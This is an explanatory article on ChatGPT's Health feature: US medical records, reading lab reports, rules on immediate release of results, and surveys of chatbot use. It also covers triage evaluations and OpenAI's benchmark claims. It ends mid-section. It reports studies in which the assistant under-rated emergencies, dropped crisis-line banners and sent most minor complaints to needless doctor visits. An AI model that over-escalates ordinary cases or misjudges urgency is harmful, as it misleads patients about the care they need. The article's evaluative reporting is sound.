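# Linking medical records and interpreting lab results in ChatGPT Health

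## Medical records, lab reports and chatbots up to the end of 2025

Health in ChatGPT is a feature of ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the US company OpenAI. It lets adults in the United States connect their medical records and data from Apple's Health app so that ChatGPT can use them to answer questions. The rollout began on 23 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), after a limited release in January. Users can also upload a lab report or a doctor's letter to a chat without connecting anything.

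By that summer, Americans had been reading their test results online for years, often before discussing them with a doctor, and many were already asking chatbots what the numbers meant. Both habits depend on what a US medical record contains, how a lab report presents results, and a federal rule that changed who sees results first.

### What a record contains and where it sits

US hospitals and medical practices keep each patient's chart in an electronic health record (EHR), the digital version of the paper folder. *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, from the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), lists what an EHR typically holds: demographic data, past illnesses and surgeries, diagnoses, medications, allergies, immunizations, vital signs, test results, radiology images, progress notes, treatment plans and billing information.

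Some of these entries are structured data. A diagnosis is a code from a standard list, a prescription has a drug name and a dose, and a blood test has a number. The rest is prose. In a visit note, the clinician writes down what the patient reported, what the examination found, and what should happen next. A specialist writes a letter back to the family doctor who made the referral, and a hospital sends a summary after discharge. Clinicians write most of this prose for other clinicians, so they use medical abbreviations. Ordinary software can easily sort and chart the coded entries, but until recently it could do little with the notes and letters except display them.

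ONC describes the EHR as a record that can bring together information from doctors, emergency facilities, pharmacies, laboratories and imaging centers, but this is more an aim than what most patients find when they log in. Each organization runs its own system and has its own patient portal, a website or app where patients can see their record. Someone who sees a family doctor, visits a cardiologist in a different group and has blood drawn at a commercial laboratory may well have three accounts, and none of them might hold the whole history.

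The best figures on access to online medical records come from the Health Information National Trends Survey, which the National Cancer Institute runs by mail and web. In the 2024 round, with 7,278 respondents, ONC found that 59% of adults had more than one portal or online record, up from 50% in 2022. Adults most often had a portal with a primary care office (68%), followed by other care providers (40%), insurers (30%), clinical laboratories (29%), pharmacies (24%) and hospitals (22%). Only 7% had used an app that combines records from different portals, up from 2% in 2022.

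### One line of a lab report

Most blood tests reach the patient as a table with one line per test. A typical line looks like this:

| Test | Value | Unit | Reference interval | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 5.3 | mmol/L | 3.5–5.1 | H |

The test name identifies the substance that the laboratory measured. The same substance can have different names on different reports, such as the liver enzyme listed as either ALT or SGPT. The value cannot be interpreted without its unit. A blood glucose of 100 milligrams per deciliter, the usual American unit, is the same as 5.6 millimoles per liter, the unit used in most of Europe.

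The reference interval on a lab report is the range that contains the middle 95% of results from a healthy comparison group. To set it, a laboratory or the maker of the test measures a group of healthy people, commonly 120 or more, puts the results in order and cuts off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. One healthy person in twenty therefore falls outside the interval on any given test. If *n* results were independent of one another, the chance that a healthy person has at least one outside the interval would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 51% for a panel of 14 tests and 64% for 20. Results in the same panel tend to move together, so the true figures are somewhat lower, but a healthy person can still expect a result or two outside the interval on a long report.

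The interval therefore describes a group and is not a target for the individual. A value just outside it may be normal for the person who has it, while a value inside it may still indicate a problem. For example, creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, can rise from 0.7 to 1.2 milligrams per deciliter and stay within many laboratories' intervals, although for that patient the rise may mean a serious loss of kidney function. The choice of comparison group also matters, because men and women differ in hemoglobin, and growing children have far higher levels of some bone enzymes than adults do.

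Some ranges in the same column are based on disease risk and are not reference intervals. The limit for LDL cholesterol usually comes from a guideline committee's judgment about the risk of heart disease. The middle 95% would be a poor guide to health in a population where high cholesterol is common. The limits for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, are likewise based on the risk of diabetes and its complications. Few reports show which kind of limit they use.

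The flag, usually H for high or L for low, marks a result outside the interval. It is crude because the laboratory's software only compares the value with two numbers, regardless of the patient's age, drugs or earlier results. A potassium of 5.2 gets the same H as a potassium of 7.0, which can stop the heart, though many laboratories add a separate mark for critical values and telephone the doctor.

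### How results came to reach patients first

HIPAA, the US law that protects health data held by providers, insurers and their contractors, has long given patients a legal right to their own records, but doctors usually saw results first. *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients* (Steitz, Sulieman and colleagues, 2021) describes how, before the rules changed, many institutions put only part of the record in the portal and often suppressed or delayed the rest. Delays were most common for results that were easy to misread or likely to distress patients, such as HIV tests, genetic tests for Huntington disease and biopsies that might show cancer. They were meant to give clinicians time to review the result and call the patient.

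The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, prohibits "information blocking", roughly any practice that interferes with access to electronic health information without a recognized exception. ONC wrote the detailed rule in 2020, and it took effect on 5 April 2021. The rule does not order hospitals to publish every result within minutes, but the Department of Health and Human Services indicated that a blanket policy of holding results back would probably count as information blocking, even if no clinician had reviewed them yet (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026, *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*). Many organizations responded by switching to immediate release.

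According to the College of American Pathologists' *Information Blocking Fact Sheet*, the information-blocking rule at first covered a restricted set of data and expanded to all electronic health information after 6 October 2022, but clinicians could not be penalized until further rules were made. The rule has been under review since. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that in October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services postponed its proposed changes to the information-blocking provisions.

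The Cures Act also brought a second duty, which got less attention at the time but matters more for a product like Health in ChatGPT. Developers of certified health software must publish an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for programs to request data, that outside apps can use "without special effort". The ONC (2020) fact sheet gives the format as Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), the standard US health systems use to exchange record data. FHIR divides a record into small packages called resources, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a lab observation. The lab resource has fields for the test, value, unit, reference interval and high or low mark, so an app can receive the whole line of the report as data instead of reading it from an image. The required access lets an app read the record but not change it.

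Developers had until 31 December 2022 to supply the required interface to their customers. The trade outlet EHRIntelligence reported that the number of certified products with it rose from five in early 2022 to 253 around the deadline. By ONC's count, 70% of hospitals already let patients reach their records through FHIR apps in 2021. The connections therefore existed well before any chatbot used them, but hardly anyone used them to combine records from different places. More than half of those who opened their records in 2024 did so with an app, but ONC notes earlier research in which patients overwhelmingly chose apps from EHR developers, health care organizations and insurers, such as MyChart from the EHR company Epic. ONC leaves open whether the 7% figure for apps that combine records reflects low demand or people not knowing that such apps exist.

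### What patients say about seeing results early

Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023) report the largest survey of patients' views on immediate release in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*. In May 2022 they emailed people who had opened test results in the portals of four academic medical centers, in California, Colorado, Texas and Tennessee. Of the 43,380 people who received the survey, 8,139 answered. Of these, 95.7% said they wanted to keep getting results as soon as they were available, even if no clinician had reviewed them. The share was almost the same, 95.3%, among those whose latest results were not normal.

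Worry was less common than critics of the rule had feared. Of the respondents who saw a result before anyone contacted them, 7.5% said they were more worried afterwards and 45.9% said they were less worried. Among people with abnormal results, 16.5% reported more worry, compared with 5.0% of those with normal results. After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, the odds of greater worry were 2.7 times as high for people with abnormal results. Nine in ten respondents said a nurse or doctor had told them why they needed the test, but across the four centers this explanation had no statistically clear effect on worry, although the researchers had hoped it would help.

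The 96% may be too high. Fewer than one in five people answered, and three of the four centers drew their sample from registries of patients who had already agreed to let researchers contact them. Everyone in the sample already used a portal. Their median age was 64; 85% were white, and about two-thirds had at least a four-year degree. The "not normal" group also included people who answered "other" or "unknown", which probably makes those with plainly bad results look less worried than they were.

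The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body of US doctors, got a rather different answer when it and a patient-owned cooperative surveyed 1,000 patients. The AMA's *Refining rules on data release can prevent harm to patients* reports that fewer than half wanted their information immediately, and 65% wanted to speak with their physician before seeing a life-changing result. The AMA published these numbers while arguing for changes to the rule, and it asked about life-changing news, whereas the academic centers asked a different question. The two surveys can be reconciled, because most results are routine, and a patient can want to see a cholesterol reading right away but hear a biopsy result from a doctor. The systematic review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* is consistent with this. In one study it covers, caregivers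 of children with cancer preferred to hear abnormal results from the child's own doctor. In another, most Dutch portal users, given the choice, set a delay of one day, and some of them later shortened it.

Most American patients don't get that choice. Richwine and colleagues used the same national survey as ONC and analyzed the 6,045 respondents who had had a test in the past year, weighting their answers to represent all US adults. In 2024, 58% saw results in a portal before hearing from their provider. Only 28% said anyone had offered them that choice.

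They also asked people whether they understood what they read, which the other studies had not done. Of those who saw results first, 66% said they understood them, and what they meant for their care, "well" or "very well". They compared this with the 89% who found information in their portal easy to understand in general. The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks, because people who understood their results "fairly well" were counted as not understanding, while those who found the portal "somewhat easy" were counted as finding it easy. The differences between groups are more informative. Among people most at ease with digital tools, 77% said they understood their results, compared with 53% of those least at ease. All these figures are self-reported, and someone who mistakes an H for a diagnosis may be quite sure of having understood.

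So a third of early readers said they could not properly interpret their result, and they had nobody yet to ask. In the four-center survey, about 40% of those who answered a question about where they went for more information said they searched the internet. The survey took place in the spring of 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

### Taking results to a chatbot

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They write an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. Chatbots are appealing for lab results because they can explain a specific line of the report in plain words and answer follow-up questions, whereas a search engine returns general pages about a topic such as potassium.

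At first people copied text from the patient portal and pasted it into the chat. From late 2023 ChatGPT could also read images, so people could share a photo of a printed report or a screenshot of the portal, and they began to upload whole documents. With all of these methods, the model works from what the user supplies. If someone pastes in a potassium of 5.3 and leaves out the blood pressure drug that raises potassium, or last year's reading of 5.2, the model can't take them into account.

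OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), a report on use up to the end of 2025, describes Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease. Between appointments, Kaplan used ChatGPT to summarize visit notes, find trends in lab results and write questions for specialists. OpenAI chose the case, so it shows what a determined patient could do with ChatGPT but not how most people used it.

The best evidence from 2025 on ordinary use is a Gallup poll of more than 5,500 adults, conducted between 27 October and 22 December and reported by Raynes and Maese in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. A quarter had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice. Of those who had done so in the past 30 days, 44% had used it to interpret medical information and 46% to understand a drug's side effects. More than half had looked things up before a doctor's visit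 (59%) or after one (56%). General chatbots such as ChatGPT or Copilot were the most common tool, at 61%, followed by AI summaries in web search, at 55%.

The health research organization KFF (2026) asked more directly about test results in a poll of 1,343 adults from 24 February to 2 March 2026. The poll asked about the past year, so most of what it measured took place in 2025. Thirty-two percent had used AI for physical or mental health information, and 19% of all adults had used it to explain tests, lab results or diagnoses. Thirteen percent of all adults, or about 35 million people, had at some point put personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes into an AI tool. Of this group, 65% said they were concerned about the privacy of such information, though only a quarter were very concerned.

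KFF's data also come closest to directly linking the immediate release of test results to chatbot use. Of the 458 people who had used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. Far more, 65%, said a major reason was wanting information quickly. The margin of error for this group was six points.

OpenAI's own numbers are much larger. The company counted more than 800 million regular users worldwide, of whom one in four asked about health care in a given week and more than 40 million did so every day. Seven in ten health conversations in the United States took place outside the hours of 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., when most clinics are closed. These counts of messages on OpenAI's own service are plausible, but the company's survey result is harder to accept. It found that three in five US adults had used AI for their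 health in the past three months. Gallup and KFF, which both used nationally representative samples and asked about longer periods, found between a quarter and a third, and their figures are safer to rely on. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a similar share from a later poll of 3,488 adults. In June 2026, 34% used chatbots for health and 20% used them to help understand lab results.

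Many people used AI for health information without trusting it. In the Gallup poll, a third of recent users trusted the health information they got from AI, a third distrusted it and the rest were neutral; 4% trusted it strongly. Even so, 14% said that it had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past month. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If a quarter of roughly 270 million adults are recent users, that is under 70 million people, and 14% of them is fewer than 10 million. The smaller number is still a lot of skipped visits, though the poll does not show how many of them were necessary.

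All these people were taking information from one portal after another and giving it to the chatbot themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), which announced the first version of the company's health product on 7 January 2026, described health information as scattered across "portals, apps, wearables, PDFs, and medical notes" and offered a direct connection to the records.

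## January to July 2026: the first version and the tests of it

OpenAI released the January version, ChatGPT Health, to a small group from a waitlist. Anyone with a free or individual paid account could join the waitlist, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI planned to open it to all users on the web and on iPhones "in the coming weeks", but the wider release came on 23 July and covered only adults in the United States. In the meantime, outside researchers tested how well the assistant judged medical emergencies, and OpenAI found that its early users had most of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT.

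### The January design

ChatGPT Health was a separate space that users opened from the sidebar. Chats there worked much like any others, with photo and file uploads, voice and web search, but Health kept its chats, files and connected apps separate from the rest of ChatGPT. It also had its own memory, the notes that ChatGPT saves about a user and uses in later conversations. Users could write instructions that applied only in Health, for example to leave out a sensitive topic.

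Users connected their medical records by signing in to each provider's portal. The connection ran through b.well, a company that supplies the infrastructure for sharing the records (HLTH, 2026). Only adults in the United States could connect records. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the help page for this version, lists lab results, visit summaries and clinical history, and warns that the data can include "anything that's in your record". If the user disconnected, b.well deleted its copy, but details that ChatGPT had already used in a Health chat or saved to memory stayed until the user deleted them.

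Wellness data came from apps such as Apple Health, which supplied movement, sleep and activity data from an iPhone. Function provided lab test insights, MyFitnessPal helped with nutrition, and Weight Watchers suggested meals for people on GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. Users could also connect Peloton, the hiking app AllTrails and the grocery service Instacart. These outside apps were off by default, and a user who had already connected one to ordinary ChatGPT had to give permission again. Once switched on, an app could receive the details it needed for a request from the health conversation, so some information left the space.

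Health could use context from ordinary ChatGPT chats, such as a recent move or a change in lifestyle, but those chats could not use anything from Health, including its files and memories. For example, ChatGPT could not look up a food allergy listed in a user's medical record when the user asked for a recipe in an ordinary chat. If a user started a health conversation in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT suggested moving it into Health. OpenAI presented the separation as a privacy measure, along with extra encryption and a promise not to train its foundation models on Health conversations.

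### A test with 60 cases

On 9 January, two days after the announcement, a team led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing the new feature. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) examines triage, the judgment of how urgently a patient needs care. The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, for a total of 60 cases. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as lab results, blood pressure and examination findings.

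The researchers then varied details that should not change the answer. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. Some messages mentioned an obstacle such as poor insurance, and some included a remark from a friend or relative, such as that it was nothing serious. The combinations gave 16 variants per case and 960 answers in total. Each variant went into a new chat, where ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model, gpt-5-mini thinking, at the time. All the patients were invented and the researchers typed in their details, so the study did not test what the assistant does with a connected record.

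Three physicians who co-wrote the study set the correct answers. Ramaswamy collected guidelines for each scenario, 85 citations in all, and the three then independently chose a level. Their agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Working from the same guidelines probably helped them agree. They settled on a single level for half the cases and accepted two neighboring levels for the rest.

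The results for the 30 cases with one correct level were:

| Correct advice | Cases | Answers | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6%, all too low |

The 52% in the bottom row, which drew the most attention, is 33 of 64 answers about two scenarios. In one, a 36-year-old with asthma is still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times. In the other, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes has early diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. ChatGPT Health under-rated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32.

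The explanations that came with the letters show where the asthma answers went wrong. In the version with measurements, the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly above normal. People breathe fast during an asthma attack, which should lower the carbon dioxide in their blood, so a raised level can mean they are tiring. ChatGPT Health described the raised level as an early sign of poor ventilation, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

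Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta). It under-rated none of them in 128 answers. Including these answers in the main result would have made the share of under-rated emergencies 33 of 192, or 17%. The percentage depends heavily on which emergencies a researcher picks. The more reliable finding is that the January version handled the textbook emergencies well but did badly on two in which the danger lies in how the illness is likely to develop.

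The comparison between the two versions of each case, with and without measurements, is more relevant to a feature that reads lab results. Overall accuracy rose from 54.6% without measurements to 77.9% with them. Most of the improvement was in cases where the patient didn't need a doctor. ChatGPT Health overrated the urgency of these cases in 95% of answers without measurements and 34% with them. For example, it advised a patient with a mild sore throat to stay at home in all 16 answers when the message included a negative strep test and a normal white cell count. Without those results, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 answers.

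ChatGPT Health under-rated the emergencies slightly more often with measurements (56%) than without (47%), a difference that could be due to chance. All five answers that under-rated ketoacidosis came from the version of the case with lab values. Those values, a blood pH of 7.3 and a bicarbonate of 18, are at the usual cut-offs for the diagnosis. The other 11 answers to the same values correctly sent the patient to the emergency department, although only details irrelevant to the urgency had changed.

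In one mental health case, normal results also affected whether ChatGPT Health showed a banner with the number of the 988 crisis line. For a 27-year-old who described suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and in none of the 16 when the message also listed normal blood results, which don't help assess the risk of suicide. Across 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four. If this failure also occurs with synced data, it could matter more in the product than in the test, because many connected records contain normal blood results.

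The irrelevant details had less influence. In the borderline cases, a remark from a friend or relative raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, but 30 of the 32 changed answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Race, sex and obstacles to care made no statistically clear difference, though the study was too small to rule one out.

### What the critics found

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that nobody consults a chatbot the way the study did. Under the study's prompt, the assistant had to answer with a letter, rely only on the message, and choose even if it would normally have asked a question first. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they ran the 60 cases on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They left out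 the variants and used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's style, asking for either a letter or an ordinary answer. Two language models then assigned each ordinary answer to one of the four levels.

| Message | Answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-rated, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording | Ordinary text | 80.6% | 35% |
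| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's style | Ordinary text | 78.7% | 50% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed across formats, but the emergency figure differed threefold between the best format and the worst. The models' written answers show why. When they could answer the patient-style messages in ordinary text, every under-rated emergency got the level "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without lab values, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. A four-letter scale can't express conditional advice like this. Sixty percent of the ordinary-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient still had to find out or report.

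An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that requiring a letter can also make models look less safe than they are. On an asthma case the group had written, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 answers when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Google models showed the same pattern, and two Anthropic models got every answer right in both formats. The first version of the paper argued that natural conversation restores performance, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that the evidence does not support this as a general claim.

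They also asked a physician with emergency experience to review a sample of answers. This physician thought the asthma patient without measurements needed same-day care rather than immediate emergency care. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay in the cases ChatGPT Health under-rated. The dispute, with three physicians on one side and one on the other, is unresolved. It affects most of the headline figure because 28 of the 33 errors were about asthma.

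Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so none of this clears it. They did look up its answers in the original data, and it got 80% of the 60 cases without variants right, about the same as the six other models. Their objection to treating the 52% as a general failure rate is convincing, but it doesn't apply to the inconsistent advice on ketoacidosis or the missing crisis banners, since neither depends on how one translates prose into letters.

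### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI's case rests on physicians' judgments of whole answers. By January, more than 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times. The physicians also write rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular conversation should contain or avoid, and OpenAI scores models against them. Its first benchmark of this type was HealthBench, and a newer one, HealthBench Professional, came out with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free product for US medical professionals. *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, in The Decoder, reported that GPT-5.4 had beaten physicians on the newer benchmark.

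HealthBench Professional has 525 cases, as *InclusionMed* (2026), a separate benchmarking paper that uses it, describes. Each is a conversation between a clinician and a model, and the model under test has to write the next reply. Physicians wrote a rubric for every case, and the score runs from 0 to 100. Long answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI corrects for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each further 500 characters cost 1.47 points:

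adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had a raw score of 64.1 with an average length of 3,228 characters. The correction subtracts 3.6 points, leaving 60.5. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers the versions made for ChatGPT.

| Model | Source | Raw score | Adjusted score |
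|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | July | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | July | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | July | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July | 62.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | August | 40.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ChatGPT version | August | 46.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ChatGPT version | August | 56.6 | 54.0 |

GPT-5.6 scored much higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, and OpenAI cited this gain when it launched Health in ChatGPT. But the benchmark uses clinicians' questions, and the feature is for patients. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0, slightly below GPT-5's 57.7. OpenAI says the older benchmark is close to the point where differences between top models are mostly noise, and that gains on HealthBench Professional better predict gains on its other internal tests. That may be right,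 but outsiders cannot check the internal tests. Becker's also pointed to the conflict of interest in a company testing its own models on a benchmark it built, in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. OpenAI has since moved to another generation of models and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September.

When the wider release began in July, paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol and free users had GPT-5.5 Instant. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.5 Instant performed on par with the company's frontier models across a group of health evaluations that included HealthBench Professional. Yet the August document gives it 38.4 on that benchmark, 13 points below the July figure for GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have used different settings, or higher scores on the other evaluations may have offset the gap.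 On 6 August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with the ChatGPT versions of GPT-5.6.

The June post reports a test using representative health conversations, which are closer to what patients ask. OpenAI had physicians write replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel compared these with model answers, 3,500 responses in all. It rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher on every criterion and found that the model missed fewer warning signs than the physicians did. The physicians may have been at a disadvantage, because doctors don't normally work by writing replies to strangers. The post also reports that health answers flagged for possible factual problems fell 71% over two months, but it doesn't give the starting rate.

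The best-known figure came from a July press briefing, where Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, was asked about a Florida man's lawsuit over ChatGPT's medical advice. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, Alexander said the latest GPT-5 models correctly recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoid needless escalation to it 99% of the time. The reported remarks do not include the number of cases, their severity, or who decided what counted as an emergency.

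### Why 52% and 1% can both be true

The two figures do not show that the share of missed emergencies fell from 52% to under 1% in six months. Some improvement is likely, because Alexander was talking about newer and larger models than the gpt-5-mini that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. But the choice of cases could produce most of the gap even if the models had not improved. The January version already got every answer right on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic tears, so it would also have scored more than 99% on an evaluation made up mainly of emergencies like these.

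The Mount Sinai study also scored answers differently from OpenAI. It counted a single letter, whereas OpenAI's physicians usually judge a written answer. Someone reading "get seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" might well accept it as a correct referral. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed how much the scoring method can change the result.

The two sides may not disagree about needless escalation, because the 65% error rate for minor complaints and OpenAI's 99% measure different things. ChatGPT Health mostly sent those patients to a scheduled doctor's appointment, and it sent none of them to the emergency department. Alexander's 99% figure covers only emergency care, so an assistant could tell everyone with a cold to see a doctor and still score 100% on it.

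A later outside test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, compared three chatbots on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-rated 4 of 50 high-risk cases (8%), while Gemini 3.5 Flash under-rated 8 and Grok 4.1 under-rated 11. With only 50 cases, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%. The 8% rate is far better than the January result but still worse than 1%, though the case mix again differs.

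Users can't rely on a chatbot to indicate which of its answers are doubtful. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the models had to choose one of the same four levels and state their confidence in the choice. They gave 23 emergencies too low a level and reported high confidence each time.

OpenAI said in July that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, so even a very low error rate would matter. If one in a thousand of them had an emergency, a 1% miss rate would mean 3,000 missed emergencies a week.

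The published figures also don't cover answers to users who have connected their health data, which was the new part of the product. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a pediatrician who helps lead OpenAI's physician network, told reporters that the company was now evaluating those answers. OpenAI's launch post says physicians tested the feature extensively before release, but it gives no results.

### Why OpenAI dropped the separate space

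OpenAI reported in July that among people with early access to the protected health space, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. At the briefing, a member of the health product team said instead that more than 70% of users were still having health conversations in the main chat. That is a share of users, not conversations, and the written figure is the safer one to use. OpenAI did not publish the number of early users, and people who sign up for a health waitlist are probably keener on such a feature than most.

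OpenAI says that health questions come up in the middle of other things. Fierce Healthcare reported that the team member at the briefing said people struggle to keep health apart from everything else they do. Someone planning meals or looking for a recipe may want ChatGPT to consider an allergy but has no reason to think of the request as a health conversation. Under the January design, ChatGPT could not use the person's medical record in such a conversation.

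The finding also weakens the privacy argument for the separate space. Its extra protections applied only to what people did there, so they didn't cover more than 70% of these users' health conversations, even though ChatGPT was designed to suggest moving such conversations into the space. In July OpenAI kept Health in the sidebar as a place to connect and manage data, and let users allow ChatGPT to use that data in any conversation. By default ChatGPT asks first, so users now decide within the chat where their health information may be used.

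## July 2026: linking a medical record or uploading a document

Users in the United States can give ChatGPT a test result by linking the account they have with a doctor or hospital, and ChatGPT then syncs the record. Anyone can instead upload the report, as people were doing long before July.

Linking began rolling out on 23 July to logged-in US users aged 18 or over on the free plan and the three individual paid plans (Go, Plus and Pro). At launch it worked on the web and on iPhones.

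### Which sources connect

Fierce Healthcare reported that hospital records come from systems that run on Epic or Oracle Health. These are the two largest suppliers of hospital EHR software in the country. Users can also link One Medical, Amazon's chain of primary care practices, and Function Health, which sells blood tests by subscription. Apple Health is still a source, as it was in January. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the company was starting with the sources that give "the clearest and most broadly useful health context".

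Most fitness apps and wearables don't link directly to ChatGPT. OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, tells owners of devices such as WHOOP, Oura and Garmin to share their data with Apple Health or its Android counterpart, from which ChatGPT can read it. Some figures are lost in the transfer, which may include sleep scores that a company calculates with its own formula.

Android users got Health later than web and iPhone users. The day after the launch, Android Authority's *ChatGPT Health is rolling out widely* (2026) reported that the feature did not support Google's health data. An autumn edition of OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* still listed only the web and iPhones, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced no Android version of Health between mid-August and 30 October. Android support probably came in November, because OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated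 19 November, mentions Health Connect, the Android system through which apps share health data. The current help page lists Android and the desktop app as supported but says the rollout is still under way. It also covers dots, the always-on agents OpenAI introduced in September.

The launch post set the minimum age at 18, but the current help page gives no minimum and explains how parents can turn Health off for a linked teen account. That suggests some teenagers can now use Health. If a parent turns it off, ChatGPT disconnects the sources and deletes the synced data, and the teenager has to link everything again if the parent later allows it.

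### Linking a provider account

The user opens Health from the ChatGPT sidebar, selects "Connect Health" or "Get started", and searches for the provider by name. The user then completes the provider's own sign-in and consent pages.

Cleveland Clinic's *How to allow a third-party app to access your health record* describes what patients of Epic-based providers see when they link an outside app. The app sends them to log in at MyChart, Epic's patient portal, so they don't type their password into the app itself. They may then see a page of details about the app, such as how it makes money, whether it shares data with others, and whether they can delete the data it collects. These details come from a questionnaire for developers, which some leave blank. To link the app, patients tick a box confirming that they have read the page and click "Allow Access". They can later remove the app from a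 list of linked apps in MyChart.

People who can also see someone else's chart, such as a child's, have to choose which one to link. If a parent links the child's chart by mistake, ChatGPT could treat the child's results as the parent's. OpenAI intends the connection for the user's own records. For anyone else's records, it recommends using a separate ChatGPT account, or uploading the files to a separate project whose memory stays within that project.

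Syncing takes a few minutes, or longer for a large history, and the user can link more accounts in the meantime. ChatGPT may also suggest linking an account during a conversation, for instance when someone asks about a recent One Medical visit but hasn't connected One Medical. With Apple Health and Health Connect, users choose which categories of data to share. OpenAI's instructions for medical records don't include this choice, though a provider's consent page may offer it.

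ChatGPT then asks the user to review lists of current conditions, current medications and family history. The user can confirm what came from the record, mark a condition or drug as no longer current, and add what is missing. The user can later make changes through the Health menu or in an ordinary chat. If someone writes that they have stopped taking a drug and asks ChatGPT to update the list, ChatGPT shows a confirmation once it has saved the change.

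These edits change only the user's profile in ChatGPT, because the feature cannot write to the provider's record. If a hospital's chart still lists a drug the patient stopped taking two years ago, the next doctor who opens the chart will see it even if the patient has corrected it in ChatGPT. The patient still has to ask the hospital to fix the chart. OpenAI does not explain what happens if a later sync brings in an entry that the user has marked as out of date.

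After that, the user can ask about the data anywhere in ChatGPT, subject to the permission setting. ChatGPT sometimes doesn't use the data when the user expects it to, and adding "@Health" to the message makes it more likely to do so.

### How the record gets from the provider to the app

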